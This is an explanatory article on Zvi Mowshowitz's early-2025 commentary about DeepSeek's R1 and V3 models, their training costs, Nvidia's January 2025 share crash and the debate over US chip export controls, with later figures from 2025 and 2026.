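# Zvi Mowshowitz on DeepSeek and chip export controls, February 2025

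## What had happened, and where did Mowshowitz write about it?

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company based in Hangzhou and owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a "reasoning" model, which is a language model that writes its way through a problem before giving an answer. R1 came close to the best American reasoning models at a small fraction of their price. The United States had been using export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Within eight days of R1's release, DeepSeek's app had topped Apple's American download chart and Nvidia, which designs most of those chips, had lost about 17% of its market value in one session. People in Washington were arguing over whether the export controls had failed or needed tightening.

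Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer, followed that argument at great length. *Bet on it*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, traces his career through the card game Magic, professional gambling and equities trading. He also wrote publicly about covid, and by 2025 he wrote mostly about AI. He publishes a newsletter on Substack and cross-posts it to LessWrong, a discussion forum with many readers in AI safety. He publishes a numbered roundup every Thursday and adds posts on a single subject when something big happens.

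The roundups are very long. The one for 6 February 2025, *AI #102*, has 31 headings and roughly 20,000 words. Mowshowitz collects what people said about AI that week, mostly on X, quotes it (often whole) and answers it, so the numbers in his posts are often other people's. For instance, the best-known estimate of DeepSeek's spending in *AI #102* comes from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, partly by way of a stock-market account that summarised it. Mowshowitz adds his judgement that SemiAnalysis has a good record on such questions. He also writes as someone who thinks AI much more capable than today's could kill everyone, and one of his regular headings is "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone".

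### V3 and R1

R1 followed V3, a general language model that DeepSeek released in late December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and answers directly, without R1's long written deliberation. In *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, Stanford researcher Charles Mok put V3 on par with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and R1 on par with OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. Mowshowitz wrote about V3 on 31 December, weeks before most of the public had heard of DeepSeek. He later agreed with Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, that V3 was the bigger technical achievement.

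DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and published a paper explaining how. Mowshowitz went through the paper in his first post on the model, *On DeepSeek's r1*. The researchers began with an experimental version, R1-Zero. They gave the base model problems with checkable answers, had it write several attempts at each, and scored every attempt against the average of its group. Training then made the better attempts more likely. The model was rewarded for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but nobody graded the reasoning itself. Over the course of training, the model's reasoning grew longer, and it began going back over its first approach to a problem, which the researchers called an "aha moment". Mowshowitz found this lovely to see but not very surprising, since the base model had learned from text full of the usual ways of solving problems.

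R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For R1, the researchers first gave the model a small set of worked examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training on other material, such as creative writing. They also added a check that the reasoning stayed in one language. Mowshowitz gave them credit for describing two more elaborate methods that hadn't worked, but one of the people he quotes pointed out that they gave almost no detail about the problems and checking programs they had used.

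Users noticed two things that have less to do with training. One was the visible chain of thought. OpenAI kept o1's reasoning hidden, whereas DeepSeek showed R1's in full, and Mowshowitz found he often preferred it to the answer: he could see where the model had misread him and fix his question. (Google's Gemini Flash Thinking had shown its reasoning some weeks earlier. As he complained, hardly anyone knew.)

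The other was that DeepSeek released R1 with "open weights", meaning that anyone could download the model's trained parameters. Other companies could host R1 on their own servers, and one engineer got a compressed copy running on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Mowshowitz liked using R1 but disliked its open release. One heading in the same post reads "Open Weights Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This".

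### "A notch below o1"

On 22 January, Mowshowitz judged R1 a real rival to o1 and vastly cheaper, but still "a notch below" it in quality and further behind the more expensive o1 Pro. He thought R1 had no competition among open models, and by the end of the month he was calling it "by far the best" of them.

Mowshowitz accepted DeepSeek's claim that OpenAI's o1 cost roughly thirty times as much as R1. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1 (a token is a word or part of one), while R1 cost about $0.55 and $2.19. He reduced the ratio to about ten to one for anyone who only wants the answer, because R1's users also pay for the reasoning. He put the reasoning at 60–80% of the output, based on a guess generated by R1.

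That discount looks like a mistake, because OpenAI billed o1's users for reasoning tokens too, although it didn't show them the text. The same post quotes a test that doesn't depend on list prices. The researcher Karthik Valmeekam tested R1 on PlanBench, a set of planning puzzles about stacking blocks, and found that it did about as well as o1-preview, the early version of o1, for one twenty-first of the cost. R1 solved 96.6% of the standard puzzles and 39.8% of a version with disguised wording.

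The "notch" was more contentious. DeepSeek's researchers described R1 as comparable to o1 on reasoning tasks. Dean Ball, a policy writer who otherwise read the episode much as Mowshowitz did, went further in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025), calling R1 the first model to publicly match o1's performance. Some of the disagreement is about which tests to count. SemiAnalysis complained that DeepSeek had left out benchmarks on which R1 didn't lead. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, R1 scored 15.8% and o1 at its low setting scored 20.5%, though R1 cost $0.06 a question and o1 cost $0.43.

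Mowshowitz also gave R1 a game-theory puzzle in which three people each name a whole number and the smallest number that nobody else has named wins. Another user had reported a correct solution. R1 gave Mowshowitz a wrong one, repeated it after he pointed out the error, and on the third try produced what he described as pattern-matched guessing. One puzzle is weak evidence, but even Teortaxes, a pseudonymous commentator and perhaps DeepSeek's keenest defender in these exchanges, conceded that o1 was "clearly substantially ahead". R1 was probably a notch below o1, then, though at its price many people had no reason to care.

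R1 drew a lot of attention even though it wasn't the best model. In AI #102, Mowshowitz passed on the journalist Kelsey Piper's explanation that most people were comparing it with the free version of ChatGPT, and often with their memory of an old version. A week earlier he had given a similar account, in which someone tries ChatGPT in its early days, decides it's a toy, misses two years of improvement, and then downloads the Chinese app that is all over the news.

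### The chips and the controls

Which chips DeepSeek had to work with depended on rules that Washington had already changed more than once.

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence, which it would normally refuse, for selling China any chip that exceeded both a threshold for computing speed and a threshold for how fast the chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's H100, then its newest chip for data centres, exceeded both. Nvidia responded with the H800, essentially an H100 with its data exchange speed cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400, and sold it legally in China. The cut matters because thousands of chips working on one model have to swap results constantly. DeepSeek's engineers worked around much of this limit and trained V3 on their own cluster of H800s, which Mowshowitz described in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* as "physically optimized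 to hell" to make hardware and software fit.

On 17 October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange test and set limits on computing power alone, which barred the sale of the H800 to China. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. It does arithmetic at roughly a seventh of the H100's speed but has more and faster memory. That makes it poor for training a large model but rather good for running a finished one, since memory often limits how fast a model runs. Reasoning models take a lot of computing to run because they write pages before they answer. The H20 was still legal to sell to China in early 2025. SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had some H100s, H800s and H20s.

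The Biden administration added more restrictions in its last months. In a discussion of DeepSeek, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the controls in this period as "mounting". On 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1, the administration announced the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers of access to advanced AI chips.

Even before R1, some people doubted that the tightening was wise. The technology newsletter Stratechery traced it to a panic in Washington over the Mate 60 Pro, a phone that the Chinese company Huawei had released with an advanced chip made in China. According to Stratechery, officials didn't understand how chips are made, mistook the phone for a breakthrough, and ended up requiring government permission for chip sales. The newsletter expected the reaction to DeepSeek to go the same way.

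### The posts, by date

Mowshowitz wrote four posts on DeepSeek over ten days in January, and they contain his fullest reasoning. In the February roundups, he mostly defends and updates it.

- 22 January, *On DeepSeek's r1*: the paper, the comparison with o1, and what an open reasoning model means for safety.
- 27 January, *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*: reactions to the app's rise and to the fall in the stock market that Monday.
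- 29 January, *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*: the $5.5 million training figure, OpenAI's response, and why he expected demand for chips to keep growing.
- 31 January, *DeepSeek: Don't Panic*: OpenAI's charge that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, reports that the Trump administration might restrict the H20, and a reply to Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.
- 6 February, *AI #102*: three sections on DeepSeek, chiefly on what it had really spent and how far behind the American companies it was.
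- 13 February, *AI #103*: the roundup for the week of the Paris AI summit, to which he gave a furious post of its own, *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*.
- 20 February, *AI #104*: a handful of short DeepSeek items.
- 27 February, *AI #105*: R1 in passing, and one item on the officials who run the export controls.

Mowshowitz's own habits changed faster than the public argument did. He used R1 heavily in January, but by 6 February he was writing about "that week I used r1 a lot" as though it were some time ago. By then he had moved all his reasoning work to o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small new reasoning model at its highest effort setting, and Gemini Flash Thinking, which Google offered for free.

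Price was part of the reason, at least for other people. In AI #102, Mowshowitz quotes Sully, a developer who builds AI into software. Sully wanted an American company to host R1 for him but couldn't find one at a decent price, and he concluded that o3-mini was better and cheaper. Two weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had said R1's price was the one thing nobody could argue with. DeepSeek's own service was still cheap, but businesses that didn't want to send their data to China had to pay more to use R1.

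Mowshowitz kept writing about DeepSeek because newspapers and politicians were still repeating claims he thought he had already addressed. In AI #102, he devoted much of the DeepSeek material to wearily correcting a New York Times opinion piece that compared the $6 million cost of training V3 with the $100 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. He likened this to comparing America's spending on growing grain with his family's bread bill.

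By 20 February, Mowshowitz's DeepSeek coverage consisted of seven items, most of them a sentence long. Virginia had banned the app from government devices, the University of Waterloo had told people to remove it, and the search company Perplexity had released a version of R1 retrained to answer questions the original censored. His alarm that week was about the planned dismissal of recently hired federal staff, including many of the government's AI specialists.

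A week later, Mowshowitz's first choice for everyday questions was Anthropic's new Claude 3.7, and he mentioned R1 mainly as a tool that Chinese government offices were reportedly using to correct documents. He also asked "What are we even doing?" after noting that the Trump administration had forced out a senior Commerce Department official who oversaw the chip export restrictions on China and had served for thirty years under several presidents.

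## What did DeepSeek's models cost, and should Nvidia have fallen?

The famous number comes from a small table in the introduction to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek's researchers trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Each trillion kept their cluster of 2,048 H800s busy for 3.7 days, or about 180,000 chip-hours, so the main run came to 2.664 million. Teaching the model to cope with longer documents took another 119,000 hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. The researchers assumed that an H800 rents for $2 an hour, and the rest is multiplication:

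2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

They were open about what they hadn't counted. The sum, they wrote, excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (In an ablation experiment, researchers take out one part of a design to find out how much it was contributing.)

### Was the figure honest?

Some people on X thought DeepSeek had made the number up, or had secretly trained on better chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, checked the number with arithmetic. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model that sends each token through only a few of its many parts, so about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters work on any one token. Multiplying six operations by 37 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens gives a little over 3 ×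 10²⁴ operations. To finish in 55 days, DeepSeek's chips had to run at only about 23% of their theoretical speed.

That is unimpressive, and Epoch's analyst found it harder to explain why the run had cost so much than why it had cost so little. The likely reason is that the chips lose time passing data back and forth, because V3's experts sit on different chips and each token passes through several experts at almost every layer.

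*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) contains a second check, which uses general formulas for training costs and arrives at about 2.5 million chip-hours. Both calculations rely on details that DeepSeek supplied, so they can't rule out a lie in which all the numbers are consistent with each other.

Mowshowitz took a similar view on 27 January. He doubted that DeepSeek had lied and said he would keep believing the figure until he saw better evidence against it. But he made fun of Teortaxes for declaring that the "Whale Will Never Lie To Us" (DeepSeek's logo is a whale), since he wouldn't say that of any AI company.

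### From V3 to R1

Mowshowitz objected to people quoting the number as the full cost of creating R1, and on 29 January he listed the problems with doing so.

The $5.576 million is the cost of V3, which DeepSeek still had to turn into R1. Nobody outside the company knew what that step cost. On 31 January Mowshowitz guessed "a few million more". A week later, in AI #102, he cited Epoch's estimate of about $1 million.

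Epoch had estimated that R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning. This assumed about 8,000 training steps, each with perhaps 1,024 problems, 64 attempts at each problem and 4,000 tokens per attempt. Epoch's analyst took the numbers of problems and attempts from DeepSeek's earlier work and warned that they were the least certain part of the estimate.

DeepSeek gave its own cost figure for R1 in September 2025, when Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The revised preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), contains the breakdown. Using 512 H800s, the researchers trained the experimental R1-Zero in 198 hours and R1 itself in about 80. They spent another 5,000 chip-hours preparing example answers. At $2 per chip-hour, the total was $294,000.

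So Epoch's estimate was more than three times too high, and Mowshowitz's guess was further off. SemiAnalysis fared worse. Its report, *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), had argued that the R1 paper omitted details of computing because they would reveal more chips than DeepSeek's story allowed for. But by DeepSeek's account, R1 needed a quarter of the cluster that had trained V3.

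The two runs together cost about $5.87 million. Mowshowitz was right that people had priced the wrong model, but correcting the mistake raises the cost by only about 5%.

The $294,000 figure soon caused the same confusion. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* states in its subheading that DeepSeek made the model for $300,000, although it explains further down that this was on top of roughly $6 million for V3. The $294,000 also excludes preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older A100 chips.

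Even V3's stated cost is probably a little low, for a reason Mowshowitz doesn't mention. DeepSeek tuned V3 partly on the outputs of an R1-type model, and the 5,000 hours listed for V3's tuning can hardly include the computing time used to build that model.

### The cluster and the people

Mowshowitz next objected to the $2 an hour. DeepSeek had used its own custom-built cluster, and a customer who spent $5.6 million at a cloud company couldn't have counted on the same efficiency. Alex Cheema, whom Mowshowitz quoted that week, put the price of an H100 at $25,000. If H800s cost about the same, 2,048 of them would cost about $51 million, nine times the advertised cost of the run, excluding the building and network.

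It would be unfair to charge all $51 million to V3, though, because the run took two months and DeepSeek still had the chips afterwards. Rental prices account for this by spreading the cost of equipment over its working life. The $51 million is better understood as the cost of getting into the business, which matters when asking whether anyone with a few million dollars can now do what DeepSeek did.

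The $5.576 million also excludes research and staff, which is a more serious omission. The V3 run went smoothly, and DeepSeek's researchers reported that they never had to go back to an earlier saved version. The failures came in earlier experiments, and nobody has estimated what those cost. Patel and colleagues wrote, for instance, that a team took several months to develop multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method of shrinking the working memory a model needs during a conversation. They put the reduction at about 93%.

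Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher whom Mowshowitz quoted on 27 January, counted 139 technical authors on the V3 paper and guessed that a year of running DeepSeek cost closer to $500 million, perhaps more than $1 billion. In AI #102 Mowshowitz also recommended an explainer by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thought a final training run usually accounts for about 1% of the capital spent developing a model. That very rough rule would put spending on V3 at around $560 million.

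This was a fairly common view among people who followed the industry. Gregory Allen told Congress in written testimony that the figure left out hundreds of earlier experiments, and that comparing it with the hundreds of millions American firms spent was not "apples-to-apples".

Zeynep Tufekci, a writer Mowshowitz had admired during covid, compared V3 with the $100 billion Stargate project in the New York Times. Stargate's money is for data centres that can train and run many models for years, while V3's $5.6 million covers two months on one cluster, so the roughly 18,000-fold difference is not a like-for-like comparison.

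Like-for-like comparisons give far smaller gaps. Amodei said that Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so DeepSeek's run was perhaps five times cheaper, which he considered no better than the usual fall in costs over time. On equipment alone, Stargate is about 77 times bigger, using SemiAnalysis's figure of $1.3 billion for DeepSeek's servers. That is still a big difference, and Mowshowitz never denied that DeepSeek had achieved a lot with little money.

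### How much had DeepSeek spent altogether?

The $1.3 billion is an estimate of everything DeepSeek had spent on servers. Mowshowitz quoted it in AI #102 along with $715 million for operating them. (The article now puts the two figures at about $1.6 billion and $944 million.)

SemiAnalysis's estimate rests on a count of about 50,000 Hopper chips. SemiAnalysis rejected a rumour that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Its analysts believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with many more of the weaker H20s on order. DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent, High-Flyer, which also used them for trading.

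Teortaxes disputed all this and thought DeepSeek might have spent less than $200 million in its entire existence. Mowshowitz replied that SemiAnalysis could be wrong, but that he had "a hard time seeing" how it could be wrong by that much.

Beyond that he was relying on the firm's track record, because SemiAnalysis kept its detailed chip model for paying clients. But a rough calculation supports the same conclusion. At $25,000 each, the 20,000 stronger chips alone would have cost $500 million. For Teortaxes to be right, DeepSeek could have bought no more than about 8,000 at that price, even if it spent nothing on staff or electricity. Otherwise most of the chips would have to be on High-Flyer's books, which isn't impossible, given how closely the two companies worked together.

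The Nature paper doesn't settle the argument. A company can use 512 chips for one job whether it owns 5,000 or 50,000.

SemiAnalysis's total is probably nearer the truth, but neither it nor the $5.6 million figure is the cost of R1. The total includes chips used for trading, for research on other models and for answering users' questions. Some coverage nonetheless reported it as the model's cost, at more than $1.5 billion.

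### The case for selling Nvidia

Nvidia's shares closed almost 17% down on Monday 27 January. The company lost more than $500 billion in value, which was then the largest one-day loss for any company.

On the Friday before, Jeffrey Emanuel, a Brooklyn blogger with experience in investment analysis, had published the best-known argument for selling Nvidia. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, which summarises a MarketWatch story, describes how the 12,000-word post spread. Emanuel counted 35 readers on its second day. Then the investors Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant shared it with their millions of followers on X.

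Emanuel argued in part that investors overrated Nvidia's defences against competitors. Willison (2025), in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia*, summarised these defences as good Linux drivers, the industry-standard CUDA programming software, the fast connections between chips that Nvidia gained by buying Mellanox, and the money to keep investing. If rivals caught up, Nvidia would have to cut prices or lose market share, however much AI grew.

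The other part was about AI companies' need for chips. Emanuel wrote, in a line quoted by the investment newsletter The Felder Report, that DeepSeek had matched its rivals at about 1/45th of the computing cost, which suggested that the whole industry had been "massively over-provisioning compute resources".

Mowshowitz answered him on 31 January. He thought the point about competition was a good one, and that R1's design might well make it stiffer. He strongly disagreed that the industry had bought too many chips. (He also wanted to know why Emanuel, having written all this, hadn't bet against the stock himself.)

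Mowshowitz had already said that Emanuel would be right if AI were close to a limit, so that extra computing hardly improved it, and people wanted it only for a fixed set of tasks. In that case, a more efficient model would reduce the number of chips needed. Mowshowitz thought nobody who took the prospect of human-level AI seriously could believe those conditions held, and that R1 itself was evidence against them.

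### Why Mowshowitz bought more

Mowshowitz owned Nvidia shares and wrote on 27 January that he had bought more that day, which is worth knowing when reading his arguments.

The main argument against Nvidia's fall was the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using in many more places. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, invoked the paradox as soon as the DeepSeek story broke, and Mowshowitz agreed that cheaper AI would raise overall demand for chips.

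If a task needs a tenth of the computing it used to, total demand for computing rises only if the lower price leads people to run more than ten times as many tasks. If they run only eight times as many, Nvidia sells fewer chips.

There were reasons to expect strong demand for chips. Fortune (2025) noted that reasoning models such as R1 give better answers when they use more computing to think, so spare chips always have a use. Nvidia's sales could grow even if its market share shrank, as long as the whole market grew enough to make up for it. Mowshowitz added that Nvidia was selling every chip it could make at the prices it chose, and would have done so with or without DeepSeek.

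By 6 February Mowshowitz thought chip pricing provided evidence, so people didn't have to speculate. SemiAnalysis had found that the price of renting an H100 from Amazon's cloud service had risen in many regions since V3 and R1 came out, and that the newer H200 had become harder to find.

The prices do support his view, since rents should have fallen if people had suddenly needed fewer chips. But they covered only a few weeks, when many companies were rushing to try R1 on their own servers, so they are weak evidence of how many chips those companies would buy three years later. SemiAnalysis itself called the Jevons paradox "overhyped", although closer to reality than the idea that the world now had too many chips.

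Mowshowitz also found the timing suspicious. DeepSeek had published the cost of V3 in December, and R1 had been out for a week. Shares fell only once the app was a hit, and he couldn't see what investors had learned about chips from that. He blamed "the vibes". People who had bought Nvidia because it kept going up got scared, and others who had borrowed to buy it then had to sell. Bitcoin also fell, for no reason related to DeepSeek.

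Emanuel's post fits that account quite well, since it contained little news about DeepSeek but went viral in the days between R1's release and the crash. But the late reaction could still have been correct if investors had been ignoring a real problem since December and only noticed it on Monday.

Late on Monday, Donald Trump threatened tariffs on chips from Taiwan, where Nvidia has its chips made. Some people wondered whether Nvidia's shares had fallen because insiders sold ahead of the announcement. Mowshowitz mostly dismissed this. The shares hardly moved on the threat, and on Tuesday they rose 8.8%, recovering nearly half of the loss.

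Nvidia's shares dropped about 5% later that week, reportedly because the Trump administration was considering restricting the H20. This time Mowshowitz thought investors had a good reason to sell. SemiAnalysis believed that Nvidia had made more than a million H20s in nine months, and the company would lose actual customers under a ban.

One explanation Mowshowitz had quoted for Monday's crash, from an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon, was that DeepSeek's success would lead Washington to tighten its limits on chip sales abroad. The report about the H20 later that week gave this explanation some support, so some of the selling may have been quite sensible. But the report moved Nvidia's shares by only 5%, so the prospect of tighter limits probably doesn't justify a 17% fall.

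### Nvidia since then

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Total revenue was 103% higher than a year earlier. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) adds that the company made a net profit of $65.3 billion and expected revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter.

This would be hard to explain if the industry had already bought far too many chips by January 2025. So far, the evidence doesn't support Emanuel's point about competition either. Nvidia kept 74.8% of its revenue after the direct costs of making its products, a higher share than one would expect if rivals were forcing it to cut prices.

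The growth in demand since 27 January doesn't by itself prove that investors were wrong that day. A share price reflects many possible futures, and only one of them happened. An investor who thought there was a one-in-four chance of a collapse in demand could have been reasonable to sell, even though no collapse followed. Demand may also have grown for reasons unrelated to cheaper models, in which case Nvidia's sales aren't even good evidence for the Jevons paradox.

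Share price and revenue can also move in opposite directions, because the price already includes the growth investors expect. According to AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026), Nvidia's shares fell about 13% after those record results, when the company was also facing an accounting investigation and a change of leadership.

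## Did DeepSeek show that export controls had failed?

The United States had spent more than two years trying to keep advanced chips out of China, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had nearly caught up anyway. The New York Times writer Tufekci concluded, "There is no containment." In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published at the end of January 2025, Amodei argued that DeepSeek had made the controls more important. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei about the controls but was appalled by the purpose Amodei wanted them to serve.

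### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Export controls would hardly matter if anyone could build a leading model for $6 million on weakened chips, so Amodei started with cost. Spending more on training gives a better model. In his invented example, a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less. If they double the efficiency of training, the 40% model costs $5 million. Amodei guessed that these improvements together cut the cost of a given level of ability by a factor of about four each year.

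He then compared V3 with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After roughly a year, the trend would cut the cost of an equally good model by a factor of three to four. He also considered V3 worse than those models, a gap he equated to about a factor of two in training cost. Together, the two factors meant that V3 could cost as little as an eighth as much as the American models without being unusual.

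Amodei wouldn't give Sonnet's cost beyond "a few $10M's". Suppose, purely as an illustration, that it was $30 million:

$30 million ÷ 4 = $7.5 million for a model as good as Sonnet, a year later

$7.5 million ÷ 2 = $3.75 million for a model as good as V3

DeepSeek's published figure of $5.576 million is about 50% above that, which fits Amodei's remark that DeepSeek was on trend at best and probably not even that.

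The result depends heavily on the inputs, though. If Sonnet cost $50 million, the same calculation gives $6.25 million, and DeepSeek slightly beat the trend. Amodei also allowed a full year of progress, although by his own dates the American models were only 7–10 months older than V3. If costs fall fourfold a year, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that period. Starting from $30 million, the calculation then gives V3 an expected cost of $4.7 million to $6.7 million, and DeepSeek's figure is in the middle of that range. "About on trend" seems fair, but "probably not even that" depends on a number Amodei did not disclose.

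Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, found Amodei's essay "quite painful to read". In his reply, which a podcast recorded as *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*, he objected partly to the evidence. He said Amodei had relied on internal tests that Anthropic hadn't published, and had compared DeepSeek's published cost with a vague one of his own. Wolf used Claude for his harder programming, but the essay left him less convinced of Anthropic's lead.

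He had a point, because the factor of two is the least supported number in the calculation and the result depends heavily on it. Without it, the trend predicts a cost of $7.5 million using the invented figure, and DeepSeek's cost was clearly lower.

### Tens of thousands of chips, or millions

Amodei didn't expect cheaper training to reduce anyone's need for chips, because companies spend the savings on smarter models. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have enough chips by then. Huawei's Ascend chips were much weaker than Nvidia's, and he doubted that Huawei could make enough of them even for China, so China would have to get millions of chips from abroad.

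Mowshowitz thought the controls were never meant to stop a company from getting tens of thousands of chips, as DeepSeek reportedly had. He argued that buyers could hide a billion dollars' worth of purchases, but that it would be hard to hide ten billion or smuggle a million chips. DeepSeek's success was therefore very little evidence about whether the controls could work at the scale that mattered to him.

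If China got millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both the United States and China. Amodei feared that China could then pull ahead even from parity, by putting more of its talent and money into military uses and drawing on its huge industrial base. If China didn't get the chips, the world would be "unipolar" at least for a while, with only the United States and its allies holding such systems. Since AI can eventually help build better AI, a temporary lead might become a lasting one. He offered this last step as a possibility, but it is why a lead of a year or two would matter so much.

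He also read DeepSeek's mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working. Some of the chips were legal, some had probably shipped before a ban, and some looked smuggled, whereas a company free to buy anything would have had only H100s. But the newsletter ChinaTalk wrote that the H800 performed about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. If so, DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the controls had barely affected, and V3 is poor evidence of whether the controls worked.

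### Mowshowitz's divided reply

Mowshowitz answered on 31 January. He was "largely inclined to agree" with the cost analysis, and he thought American companies could match DeepSeek's prices if they wanted to. He supported the controls too, and said failing to enforce them would be "a major mistake". He thought DeepSeek had spent so little because it couldn't get more chips. If its methods produced V3 for $5.6 million, he reasoned, the same methods with $56 million or $560 million ought to produce something better.

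Mowshowitz objected to how Amodei wanted to use the lead. He read the essay as a call for America to race towards self-improving AI and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. He found this "alarming and deeply disappointing" from a company founded to make AI safe. He joked about how recently Anthropic had said it didn't want to speed up AI capabilities.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts a podcast about AI, counted 24 uses of "control" in the essay, all in references to export controls. He found no uses of "safe", "safety" or "alignment".

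A word count is a slightly unfair way to criticize an essay about trade policy. Amodei recommended denying China chips, and he never told American companies to hurry. But the omission matters because his argument depends on AI systems building their successors. If people can't control those systems, it is little comfort that they are running in the United States. And a reader who believes that whoever builds such systems first, probably within two years, will gain a lasting advantage has good reason to hurry without being told.

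Mowshowitz also doubted that there would be two sides. He could imagine several rival American companies with powerful AI, or a mix of American and Chinese ones. He thought it was unclear whether governments would control the companies or the companies would end up controlling the governments. A 404 Media writer criticized the same passage more bluntly. If forced to choose, the writer would take an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one, but didn't see why those should be the only two choices.

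The criticism got harsher in AI #102. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had defended the heads of the leading AI companies, saying they had been fairly open about the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz called that "bullshit". He wrote that the company heads had signed a public statement on the risk in 2023 and had been walking it back since, while Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman published editorials calling for national races. He still thought Anthropic seemed safer than its competitors, but that was no longer enough for him.

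### "Export controls have already failed"

Teortaxes, a pseudonymous defender of DeepSeek, had meanwhile tagged Mowshowitz on X to gloat. He argued that DeepSeek used its chips so efficiently that it probably already had enough to reach AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can). If so, the controls had already failed.

Mowshowitz thought this very unlikely, but argued that it wouldn't matter even if it were true. An AGI could design and make more chips, so the race would continue, and the country with more computing power would still have an advantage. In that case, he argued, America would have started the controls "not a moment too soon" and should tighten them fast.

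This is only half an answer, because if the controls were meant to keep China from building AGI, and China had the chips to build it, then they had failed at that purpose, however useful they might be afterwards. Mowshowitz was defending a more modest aim, to keep China's computing power below America's for as long as possible. In the same post, he relayed a similar view from Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Brundage thought superhuman AI was getting easier to build every month, so America wouldn't be the only country with it for long, and that this made the controls more important.

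The modest aim is easier to defend, but it makes the position hard to refute, because its supporters could cite weak results from DeepSeek as evidence that the controls worked and strong results as a reason for the US to tighten them.

Wolf had another reason for thinking there was no real arms race. DeepSeek had published its model and most of its methods, so a company in Europe, Africa or America could use them without depending on China. He was right that R1 was available to everyone, and American companies could copy its methods too. But Amodei was worried about who could train a much bigger system later, which requires chips as well as methods.

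### Did scarcity make DeepSeek better?

A subtler objection is that Chinese engineers had learned to manage without the best chips because of the controls. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argued this in detail. To cope with the H800's slow connections, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip to manage communication, which required writing instructions at a much lower level than Nvidia's usual software allows. Thompson thought nobody with H100s would go to such trouble, because they would just use more chips, as American companies did. He concluded that the early controls "seem to have directly led to DeepSeek's innovations".

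Amodei denied it. He wrote that DeepSeek's engineers were very talented and hadn't been much shorter of resources than American companies. Mowshowitz was closer to Thompson on this point, since he repeatedly said that a lack of chips held DeepSeek back.

Thompson seems right about the communication work, which makes little sense on any chip other than the H800. It's less clear that scarcity explains the rest. DeepSeek's method of shrinking a model's working memory saves money on an H100 as well as an H800, and any company serving users would want it.

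Thompson still thought the United States was "justified in keeping them away from China", and that DeepSeek would be even more effective with more computing power. But he worried that, in the long run, the same techniques would work on Huawei's chips, and that shutting China out was giving it a reason to build its own chip industry.

### Nearly two years later

AI #102 also included Wildeford's forecast that DeepSeek, which he put six to eight months behind OpenAI, might fall further behind, because it was short of money and chips and because reasoning models had only just reached the stage where copying was easy. Amodei also expected that stage to end quickly. Mowshowitz added that keeping up would soon cost orders of magnitude more.

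The gap in computing power has turned out much as they expected. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of the largest AI sites in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated how much heat those could remove, and worked out how much equipment the buildings could hold. They estimated that the site has about 113,000 working Ascend chips, equal to about 81,000 H100s (plausible range 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

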